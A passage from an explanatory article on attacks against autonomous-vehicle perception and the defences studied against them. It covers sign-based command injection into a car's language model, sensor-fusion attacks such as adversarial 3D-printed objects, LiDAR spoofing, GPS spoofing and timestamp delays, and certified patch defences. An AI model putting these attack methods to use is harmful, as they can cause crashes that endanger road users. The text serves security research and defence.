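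As a compromise, a separate classifier could recognise standard road signs and pass on only fixed meanings, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30", while the software masks all other text. This resembles the advice to accept only a small, well-defined subset of SQL. It would keep most free-form commands away from the language model, but it would also hide a handwritten warning that a bridge is out, and the classifier would still accept a forged stop sign.

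Teymoorianfard and colleagues use a small vocabulary in a related way, to correct misspelled instructions before they reach the model. In tests on recorded scenes, this cut the success rate of attacks on the model's overall explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%. The method would not stop a correctly spelled malicious command.

**Restricting what the language model may command.** Designers could let a car's language model choose only among actions that other software has already judged safe. A sign might then change the car's route but could not send it into pedestrians the other software had detected. For robots, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) argues that designers should assume an attacker may control both the planning model and the untrusted text it receives.

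The restriction may not prevent forced stops, because stopping usually counts as safe. *AuthGuard-R* notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped, and a sign announcing a danger ahead might do the same to a car. The restriction would also allow a wrong turn onto an ordinary road, which may be enough for the attacker.

### Whose signs a car should follow

Authentication would solve much of this problem for a machine that takes instructions only from a known group of people, as a household robot could from a family. Burbano and colleagues point out that this doesn't work on public streets, where a car has to respond to strangers. Their group still plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions, according to UC Santa Cruz.

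The same words can have different authority depending on who displays them. A passenger may choose the destination but can't authorise the car to drive through a red light. A permanent road sign applies to all the traffic in its lane, but a road worker's temporary board may override it, and a police officer can overrule a traffic light. An advertisement or a passer-by's placard has no authority over traffic.

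Human drivers judge such instructions by uniforms, cones, parked work vehicles and the behaviour of other traffic. A model could learn to use the same clues, but an attacker can buy a high-visibility jacket and a few cones. A road authority could also send cars a digitally signed message about a closure, and the cars could verify who sent it, which they can't do with a painted board. But a police officer who has just arrived at an accident may not have had time to send one.

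The car could slow down or stop for an unconfirmed sign, since a false alarm usually causes only a delay, but require further evidence before obeying a sign to do something it would otherwise classify as unsafe. This would limit the damage from a false "go" sign, though false "stop" signs would remain a nuisance. The car would also sometimes wait in front of a real police officer directing it through a red light. Remote staff could resolve such a case, unless a large incident overwhelmed them as the San Francisco power cut did.

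## Checking sensors against each other and against physics

A car can confirm a doubtful sign or obstacle only if it has a second source of information, and most driverless cars carry several sensors that could provide one. Suppose an attacker deceives the camera with probability p and the LiDAR with probability q. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, then

P(both succeed) = pq

Two attacks that each succeed one time in ten would both succeed one time in a hundred if they were independent. The false detections would also have to match, because a false pedestrian in the image doesn't support one three metres away in the point cloud.

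The protection depends on how the software combines the sensors. The table assumes that the attacker tries to deceive every sensor and has an independent 10% chance of success with each.

| Rule for accepting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

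With two sensors, a rule that makes objects harder to hide also makes them easier to fake. A third sensor helps against both attacks, but only if the sensors fail independently.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that premise in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They say designers assume that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once, so some fusion algorithm can always rely on the sensor that still works. The car's software also has to identify that sensor.

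### When camera and LiDAR disagree

Suppose a laser attack removes a pedestrian's points from the LiDAR scan while the camera still has a clear picture of her.

In late fusion, the camera's detector returns a box around the pedestrian and the LiDAR's detector returns nothing. A hand-written rule may then determine whether the software keeps the unmatched camera box, discards it or gives one sensor priority. Cao and colleagues point out that engineers can interpret and debug such rules more easily than a neural network, and can add safety rules to them.

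In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before detection, so there are no separate results to compare. As a crude model, let c and l be the strength of the camera and LiDAR evidence, from 0 to 1, and let the detector report a pedestrian if

w_C c + w_L l > 0.5

If a system weights camera evidence at 0.2 and LiDAR evidence at 0.8, a pedestrian who scores 0.9 on the camera and zero on the LiDAR gets a combined score of 0.18 and goes undetected. A real network is far more complicated, but its training also determines how much each sensor counts, and the developers may not know the balance.

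In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues paired a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan, and MVXNet, an early-fusion detector, reported a pedestrian who was no longer in the camera's view. When they paired an old image with a current scan, MVXNet again followed the LiDAR, which this time was right.

### One object that evades both sensors

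A sticker changes an object's colours, which LiDAR barely registers. Researchers had used lasers to deceive LiDAR detectors, but not camera detectors. An attacker could combine the two methods but would have to synchronise them precisely. Cao's group instead changed the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud.

The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to each sensor. Software then adjusted the shape repeatedly until the system failed to detect the object from the combined sensor data. This white-box attack targeted the fusion algorithms in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. It succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. Objects designed against one fusion algorithm also worked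 against another about 75% of the time.

The group also 3D-printed its objects. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect one of the printed objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, an object evaded the camera and LiDAR simultaneously at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The simple product pq doesn't apply here, because one shape causes both failures. The general formula is

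P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(LiDAR fails, given that the camera fails)

and the attacker designs the object to bring the last factor close to one.

The attack did not target radar, which might have detected the object. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a separate emergency brake with radar or ultrasonic sensors could intervene, but cite a study in which popular cars' emergency brakes failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. The *SoK* by Khan and colleagues also lists a 2024 attack with objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together. A third sensor therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule out a single cause of failure in all three.

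### Agreement through one altered sensor

An attacker may need to alter only one sensor's data if the result still matches the other sensor. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, exploits the fact that a single camera measures direction but not distance. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number changes neither u nor v, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. The lines of sight through a camera's bounding box form a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real object but at a different distance.

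Two sensors can check each other only on quantities that both measure. Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and the attacker creates a false one of the same size at 25 metres. The false car would look 80% as wide and high. If its box lies inside the real car's box in the image, it covers 64% of that box, enough to count as a match under a 50% overlap rule. The *SoK* by Zhang and colleagues explains that the attacker chooses the region so that the LiDAR dominates the fused result. The attacked car would then overestimate the gap by five metres, although nothing in the camera image had changed. A radar might expose the error because it also measures distance.

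Fused position estimates can fail in a similar way. A common method weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. If LiDAR positioning has an expected error of 0.1 metres and GPS an expected error of one metre, GPS gets about 1% of the weight, and a false shift of five metres in the GPS position moves the estimate by only five centimetres. If the LiDAR's expected error also rises to one metre, perhaps on a road with few landmarks, the same shift moves the estimate by 2.5 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that spoofs GPS at such moments, when GPS can override more reliable sources, and can steer the car off the road.

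Sensors can also depend on each other directly. Some cars use satellite positions to correct LiDAR scans for the distortion their movement causes, so false satellite signals can corrupt the point cloud. Zhang's group doubts that the published version of this attack is feasible, because its design requires the victim's LiDAR data.

### A phantom pedestrian in simulation

Khan and colleagues proposed attacking the camera and LiDAR with separate signals. An infrared laser would project a pedestrian-like pattern into the camera, while a second device would inject matching points into the LiDAR data. The attacker would need to know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and to synchronise the signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

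They simulated the outcome by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding a cluster of points at the same place in the LiDAR scan. In the scene they present, the detector gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car further away.

This is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as LiDAR-only. In its standard form, PointPillars would have responded to the added points whether or not the image contained a pedestrian. The simulation also left out the infrared filters on car cameras and the difficulty of placing LiDAR points exactly.

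### Sensor readings from different moments

Fusion depends on sensor readings that describe the same moment. Shahriar's group developed an attack called DejaVu that delays one sensor's data without changing its content. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, and can then disturb the clocks, falsify timestamps or resend old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. The fusion software pairs readings by timestamp, so it matches an old scan with a current image.

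The table shows how a one-frame delay affects the detection and tracking of cars. The detection scores (mean average precision) and the tracking score rise with correct results and fall with false ones.

| Model | No delay | LiDAR late | Camera late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection | 84.1 | 9.7 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection | 88.8 | 30.5 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | 82.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.9 |

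The detectors depended mainly on the LiDAR, and the tracker mainly on the camera. When the camera was three frames late, the tracking score fell by 73%, to 22.1. Delaying both sensors equally hardly affected tracking, because their readings still matched.

When MVXNet's score fell from 84.1 to 9.7, it may still have been detecting many of the cars but placing them slightly out of position. KITTI, the dataset used in this test, normally counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than 70%. For a four-metre car, a box of the right size misses that threshold if it is about 0.7 metres too far forward or back. KITTI's LiDAR scans about ten times a second, so a relative speed of 25 km/h produces that error in one frame. The BEVFusion result is harder to interpret, because its score stayed at 30.5 whether the LiDAR was one frame late or five, although a longer delay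 should cause larger errors.

The group's closed-loop simulation gives clearer evidence of danger. In one run, Autoware repeatedly received old LiDAR scans with new timestamps, missed an oncoming truck and crashed into it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a real vehicle. They recommend cryptographically signed timestamps from secure hardware and checks against the car's own motion, but they did not test these defences either.

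### What fusion still prevents

Most published attacks target a single sensor, and Zhang and colleagues consider fusion a significant obstacle to them. An object that an attacker removes from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. The group also cites benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust against such attacks.

However, of the 59 object-detection or localisation attacks that Khan's group reviewed, researchers had tested only four against fusion. The other 55 may work much less well on a car with several sensors than their published success rates suggest, but nobody has shown that fusion stops them. The group found that researchers often recommend fusion as a remedy without testing it against the attack they describe.

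The successful attacks on fusion generally need more than a sticker or a lamp. Cao's group knew the target algorithm, and DejaVu requires access to the car's network. Fusion probably protects against many simpler attacks, although an early-fusion model that largely ignores its camera can protect less than one would expect from its number of sensors.

### Free space and shadows

A consistency check tests whether a reading is physically possible, sometimes with data from only one sensor. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* after noticing that 60 false LiDAR points could make a detector report a car a few metres ahead, where a real car should produce about 2,000. Detectors learn from partly hidden and distant cars that a car may have few points, but they don't learn that a nearby car in full view must have many.

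The check, called CARLO, uses the fact that laser beams can't pass through a car. It first divides the detected bounding box into small cells and calculates

F = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

A cell is free if a beam passed through it on the way to a more distant point, and F is the fraction of the box's cells that are free. F is low for a real car, which blocks most of the beams, and high for a sparse cluster of false points. The F values for real cars and false clusters did not overlap in the study's data, but the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle.

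A quicker test counts points instead:

G = points behind the box / all points in the same directions

If many beams reached something behind a supposed car, the car probably isn't there. Checking for this with G took about five milliseconds but was less precise than F, partly because of points from the ground. CARLO therefore uses G to settle the obvious cases and F for the rest. The combination takes 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average.

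CARLO cut the average success rate of the group's black-box attack on three detectors from about 80% to 5.5%. It caught about 95% of the false cars, and at least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were false. The real vehicles it flagged were all at least 40 metres away. It also removed some of the detectors' own errors, such as a flower bed that one had misclassified as a car.

Sun and colleagues then designed an attack to evade CARLO by making the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less free space. The attack failed because it moved all the false points together and hardly changed the size of the box. This result applies to an attacker who can inject at most 200 points. The false wall that Sato and colleagues later created had about 1,000 points, and a dense enough surface might leave too little free space for CARLO to detect.

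Another method, Shadow-Catcher, examines the area behind an object. A solid object keeps the laser from reaching the ground there, which leaves a shadow in the point cloud. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the shadow on flat ground has length

L = dh/(H − h)

A one-metre-high obstacle ten metres from a LiDAR mounted two metres above the road should cast a ten-metre shadow. If the LiDAR still measures the road there, the obstacle is probably false.

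CARLO checks only the boxes that a detector reports, so it can't find an object that an attacker has hidden. The object's shadow might reveal it, because a hidden pedestrian still blocks the beams. But a removal attack that fills the scan with random points could also cover the shadow.

### Stability, motion and maps

Many attacks work only in some frames, so software can require an object to remain visible for a set time before responding to it. A one-second rule would have rejected the phantoms that fooled commercial systems in less than half a second. It would also delay the response to a real pedestrian, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second.

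Object trackers tolerate short gaps in detection, so they may keep a false object even if the attack fails in some frames. Attackers can also adapt to these checks. Zhang and colleagues mention a projector attack, SLAP, that switches its image on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly detectors. A GPS spoofer can start with a tiny error and increase it slowly, so that no single change looks suspicious.

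Motion checks compare an object's path with what is physically possible. If an object moves from position x₁ to x₂ in time Δt, then

|x₂ − x₁| ≤ v_max Δt + e

where v_max is the highest plausible speed and e allows for measurement error. A pedestrian who jumps five metres between frames a tenth of a second apart would be moving at 180 km/h. PercepGuard, a published defence, compares an object's class with its movement and would be suspicious of a "person" who moves like a car. PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors and over time.

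A false object that moves plausibly can pass these checks. Zhang's group considers it difficult to create a false vehicle within five metres of a modern LiDAR, but argues that a moving one at medium range could also cause hard braking if the car's software predicts that their paths will cross. Shahriar's group did not test PercepGuard or PhyScout, but argues that both would miss DejaVu because old sensor data still shows real objects on plausible paths.

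A map holds information from before the attack, so the software can check a sign that suddenly appears against it. Zhang and colleagues list missing map data as a condition for some sign attacks to succeed. But some systems build their maps from the car's camera images as it drives, so an attack on the camera can also corrupt the map. The survey cites work in which a single roadside flashlight was enough to do this. A car with a false GPS position might also compare a genuine sign with the wrong part of the map.

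### Challenging the echo

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors can test an echo by varying the signals they send. PyCRA, a defence from 2015, switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments. Let b be 1 while it is on and 0 while it is off, r the true echo, a the attacker's signal and n noise. The receiver measures

z = br + a + n

When b is 0, the receiver should pick up only noise, so a stronger signal points to an attacker. This works because an attacker needs time to notice that the transmitter has stopped. If that takes 100 nanoseconds, the false signal continues for at least that long, and a receiver that measures every 10 nanoseconds can detect it, while one that measures every microsecond may miss it. The randomised LiDAR pulses described earlier rely on the same principle.

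An active challenge can't reveal the 3D-printed cone, because the cone returns genuine echoes.

### False alarms per hour

If a check gives one false alarm in 10,000 frames and runs at ten frames a second, the number of false alarms per hour is

10 × 3,600 × 1/10,000 = 3.6

A car that drives for an hour a day would have about 1,300 false alarms a year. If it met one real attack in 10,000 hours of driving, and the check always caught it, the check would raise 36,000 false alarms for each real one. A driver or remote operator would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at every alarm would also be dangerous.

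CARLO's precision of at least 99.5% may not hold in ordinary traffic, because the test scans contained false cars and ordinary traffic has almost none. If each test scan contained one false car, that precision means CARLO wrongly flagged at most about one real vehicle in every 200 scans. At ten scans a second in similar traffic, it could raise up to 180 false alarms an hour, although only for vehicles at least 40 metres away.

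Requiring two alarms in a row would delay each alarm by a tenth of a second. It would probably reduce false alarms less than if they were independent, because a reflective lorry that confuses the check in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. If they were independent, their probability would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, or about one false alarm in 2,800 hours. Combining different kinds of check, such as free space and agreement with radar, should reduce false alarms more than repeating the same check, as long as the same lorry doesn't confuse both.

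## Filtering inputs and certifying the model's answer

Consistency checks need a second reading, from another sensor or an earlier moment, but other defences work on a single image or on the model that interprets it. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these defences into preprocessing, detection and model enhancement. Preprocessing is meant to remove the disturbance before the model receives the image. Detection raises an alarm without changing the image, and model enhancement includes training the model to withstand the disturbance. Some researchers have the more ambitious aim of proving that no disturbance of a stated kind can change the model's answer.

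### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple version in 2014. Researchers now usually write the method as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here Δ is the set of disturbances the attacker may use, and L is the loss, as before. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the disturbance δ that maximizes the loss on image x. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

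The inner problem has an exact solution for a model that reports a stop sign when a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, is positive. As with the linear scores described earlier, changes of up to ε per pixel can lower the sum by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, so the model is certain to recognise the sign only if

w·x > ε Σ|wᵢ|

If the sum is 3 and the absolute weights add up to 100, the model withstands changes of 0.02 per pixel but not 0.04. Adversarial training would favour weights that leave a wider margin.

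A deep network has no formula for the worst disturbance, so the training software searches for it in several small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss. Every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The search can also miss the worst disturbance, so a model that resists every attack in training may still have weaknesses.

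The result depends heavily on Δ. A model that has learned to withstand faint changes across the whole image may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on a sign. Developers can include patches in Δ, but then the inner search has to cover positions as well as patterns. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Filters and attackers who know about them

A filter must distinguish a patch from the rest of the image. LGS, a filter from 2019, is based on the assumption that patches contain unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, so it finds and smooths areas with such changes. Other filters use a separate network to locate patches, or a generative model trained on clean images.

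In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine filters on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people from detection. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with missed and false detections. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7. LGS raised it to 71.6 and the best filter, NutNet, to 76.5.

These patches were not designed to get past the filters. To defeat LGS, an attacker can add a penalty for sharp changes when designing the patch p:

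min_p L_attack(p) + λ Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

where L_attack is low when the detector misses the person, the sum runs over neighbouring pixels i and j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The result is a smoother patch that LGS is less likely to notice. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could bypass LGS fairly easily in this way, because sharp changes are typical of some patches but not necessary for an attack.

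The best-known case of this problem comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Standard attacks failed because they could not follow the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

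They did this by substituting smooth approximations for steps that had no usable gradient. When a defence made random changes to the image, they averaged over many of those changes, just as expectation over transformation averages over camera views.

Researchers now expect a defence to withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the disturbance against the filter and the model together. A careful test uses several attack methods and runs each for enough steps to succeed. It also checks the attack itself by allowing it to change every pixel freely. An attack that still fails under these conditions is probably faulty.

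In Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests, a patch-locating filter called SAC was easy to bypass, while another, PAD, remained fairly robust. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. Given the 2018 results, this calls for caution, because a better attack might overcome that difficulty. The resistance of two other filters, Zmask and Jedi, has a more reassuring explanation. They look for properties that make patches effective, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

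PAD has other drawbacks for a vehicle. It takes about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet takes less than a tenth of a second. In tests with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which has the same effect as a successful hiding attack.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need examples of attacks. One common approach uses the features φ(x), a list of numbers that the network calculates from the image shortly before giving its answer. If μ_c is the average of these features over the training images of class c, the software can calculate

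D(x) = min_c ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖

and raise an alarm when D(x), the distance to the nearest class, exceeds a threshold.

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily an attack. A child in a dinosaur costume may look unlike anything in the training set, and the car still has to brake. A forged stop sign on an ordinary post is an attack, but it looks just like the real signs the model was trained on. An attacker who knows the detector can also design a patch that keeps D(x) below the threshold.

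Some attackers use image generators to make patches that look ordinary to people too, such as ones that resemble a dog or a cartoon. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, SAC raised the detectors' score from 36.6 to 48.8 against one conventional type of patch, but did not improve the score of 73.5 against one natural-looking type. The higher starting score shows that the natural-looking patches were also much weaker attacks.

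SAC had learned to recognise patches from examples, so a wider range could help. After SAC was retrained on the benchmark's larger collection, its score against a type of patch missing from that collection rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Another filter, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same patches.

### The radius of randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids the need to guess the next attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the model's most frequent answer.

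Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer under this noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. If an attacker adds a disturbance of size r, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the values, then in the worst case the probabilities become

p_A′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

p_B′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer can change only when the two probabilities meet, which happens at

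R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

No disturbance smaller than R can change the answer. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from many noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Now take a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every value by 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. It changes 7,500 values, so its size is

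√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

The certificate does not cover this patch. It doesn't even cover a shift of 0.5 in all three colour values of a single pixel, which has a size of about 0.87. To reach a radius of 43 with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 34, which would add enough noise to obscure the image. Randomised smoothing of this kind is better suited to faint disturbances across the whole image than to patches, which make large changes in a small area.

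### Double masking on six pixels

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a way to certify a model's answer against patch attacks by covering parts of the image with masks and comparing the model's answers. It works with any image classifier. It assumes that the attacker can put anything in the patch and place it anywhere, but that the defender knows the patch's maximum size.

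Take an "image" of six pixels in a row that shows a stop sign, and a patch that covers at most two neighbouring pixels. Three masks are enough, each three pixels wide. Mask A hides pixels 1 to 3, B hides 3 to 5, and C hides 4 to 6. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. In general, if neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is up to p pixels wide, each mask needs a width of

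m = p + s − 1

which in this case is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Suppose the attacker places the patch on pixels 3 and 4. The software applies each mask separately:

| Mask | Pixels hidden | Part of the patch still visible | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | Pixel 4 | Speed limit |
| B | 3–5 | None | Stop |
| C | 4–6 | Pixel 3 | Speed limit |

If all the answers agreed, the software would return that answer. Since they don't, it tests each answer that differs from the majority with additional masks. It keeps mask B in place and adds A, B and C in turn. Mask B already hides the patch, so the model's answer is "stop" each time, and the software returns "stop" even though most of the original answers were wrong.

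The attacker might try to make the model answer "yield" under mask A. The software would then test that answer too. Masks A and B together hide the whole patch, so the model would answer "stop" when both are applied. The software would reject "yield" because the answers under mask A disagree.

This works for every possible patch if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. Let x be the clean image, x′ the patched one, y the correct label and m₁ a mask that hides the patch. Writing ⊙ m for applying mask m, for any other mask m₂,

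f(x′ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y

The patched and clean images are identical once the patch is hidden, so the attacker has no influence on these answers. The software could return a wrong label in only three ways, and each leads to a contradiction:

- All single-mask answers agree on the wrong label. But the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority answer passes the test with additional masks. But one of those masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
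- No minority answer passes, and the software returns a wrong majority answer. But then the correct label was in the minority, and it would have passed.

To certify a labelled test image, the software therefore checks every pair of masks on the clean version. Three masks give six combinations, and the 36 masks that Xiang and colleagues normally use give 666.

In the main tests, the patch was a single square covering up to 3% of the image. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the image, a 2% patch would be about 11 centimetres wide. The method can allow for other shapes or several patches, but it then certifies fewer images. In a test on 500 images, the certified share fell from 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image to 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each.

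### Certified results for classifiers

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly no matter which patch of the permitted kind an attacker adds. Most researchers measure it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports high certified accuracy with a single round of masking. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to images that may already contain a patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies double masking to German traffic signs.

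| Work | Images | Patch size | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Computing cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | About 0.67 seconds |
| Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) | 1,176 model runs, by their formula |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | About 2.4 seconds to certify |
| Saxena and colleagues | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | Up to 666 model runs |

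The 75.5% figure needs more support. Lyu and colleagues use enough masks to hide every possible patch k times. If the model's answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the software returns that class. The four theorems in the paper's main text address how well the masks cover the patch, not whether this vote produces the right answer. An attacker might also make a wrong class appear exactly k times, and there is no second round of masking to resolve this.

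The single round also saves less computation than it seems to. Lyu and colleagues describe their method as much more efficient because its computation grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically. But their setting for a 2% patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while double masking with 36 masks needs at most 666 combinations.

The traffic sign study shows why results on ordinary photographs may not apply to driving. With normal training, the better of Saxena and colleagues' two models had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. The defence also lowered accuracy under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

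The group then trained the model on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%. The model presumably learned to use the parts of the digits that remained visible, or other clues on the sign. The group trained each model only once and tested it on 2,000 images with digital patches, so the result still needs to be confirmed with real stickers.

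A car also can't use a certified accuracy of 60% to determine whether the particular sign ahead is safe from attack. That figure is measured on clean images with known labels, but the car doesn't know the sign's correct label or whether its image is clean. The car could check whether all the masked answers match the unmasked one, but it gets no certificate if a patch has already changed the unmasked answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer, so the answers disagree.

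Zhou and colleagues solve this by looking for one mask M₁ whose answer stays the same when the software adds any three further masks:

f(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂ ⊙ M₃ ⊙ M₄) = f(x ⊙ M₁) for all M₂, M₃, M₄

If the image contains at most one patch, this guarantees that the software returns the answer it would have given without the patch. The method recovered and certified the correct answer for 35.1% of the images that the model had misclassified because of a patch covering 0.5% of the area. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser, could certify none of them. Because its guarantee is stronger, the new method certified fewer clean images against a 2% patch, 39.5% compared with 53.4% for *PatchCURE*.

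Even this certificate can apply to a wrong answer. If the model misreads the clean image in the same way under every combination of masks, the method certifies the mistake. It could also certify the model's answer for a forged stop sign, because the model correctly recognises what the image shows.

Guaranteeing an alarm is easier than guaranteeing a correct answer, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) takes the easier approach. Using a similar earlier method, Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. But an attacker can use a patch to keep the alarm on, which leaves a driverless car with no answer to act on.

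### Certified object detection

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several kinds of object in an image, but such a list doesn't include the objects' locations, which a car needs.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) addresses hiding attacks, in which a patch makes a detector miss an object. The software draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, masking one side and then the other. If a pedestrian stands on the left and the patch is on the right, masking everything to the right of a line between them removes the patch and lets the detector find the pedestrian. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, the detector may have to recognise the pedestrian from the legs alone. The software then combines the boxes from all the masked images and removes duplicates.

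The certificate guarantees a box b′ with the right class that covers more than a set share T of the real object's box b:

|b ∩ b′| / |b| > T

This is a weaker requirement than accurate detection, since a box around the entire image would meet it. The car would detect a pedestrian but might not locate them. The certificate also doesn't cover appearing attacks.

An earlier method, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 30% of objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when a single patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many objects in their experiments and lost about 1% in normal performance.

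These two methods were still the only certified defences in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. Against one type of patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32.2 to 69.2, while NutNet raised it to 87.4. An attack designed against NutNet might erase its lead, whereas ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds for the objects it certifies. But ObjectSeeker requires a lot of computation, because it runs the detector two extra times for each line. With the 30 lines used in the benchmark, that is at least 60 runs per image.

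Computing time is also a problem for certified classifiers. PatchCleanser needs 0.67 seconds for one image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres. Using fewer masks cuts the time to 0.08 seconds but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or spreading the work over several processors.

All these certified results come from image datasets rather than vehicles in service, so they don't show that any production system uses a certified defence. Outsiders can't easily rule it out either, because manufacturers generally keep their perception software secret.

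## From a perception error to a dangerous manoeuvre

An error on one image can cause a crash only if it carries through the rest of the driving system and changes the steering or braking at a moment when it matters. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for papers that traced an attack on a learned model through to a failure of the vehicle. They found 9,748 papers in their search and kept 21. They also cite work in which attacks fooled a model but did not make the vehicle fail, largely because the attacks were designed without regard to physical details such as sensor position and how fast a car can steer or brake.

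### Which errors survive

In their *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues describe this chain as a graph whose nodes are physical attacks, software errors, and consequences on the road. Each link has a condition that the error must meet to go further. Most of these conditions concern four properties of the error.

| Property | What it measures | How an error can fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error | A false car appears in the wrong lane |
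| Continuity | How consistently the error lasts from frame to frame | A false car appears once, and the tracker ignores it |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults | A small shift in position disappears in the sensor noise |
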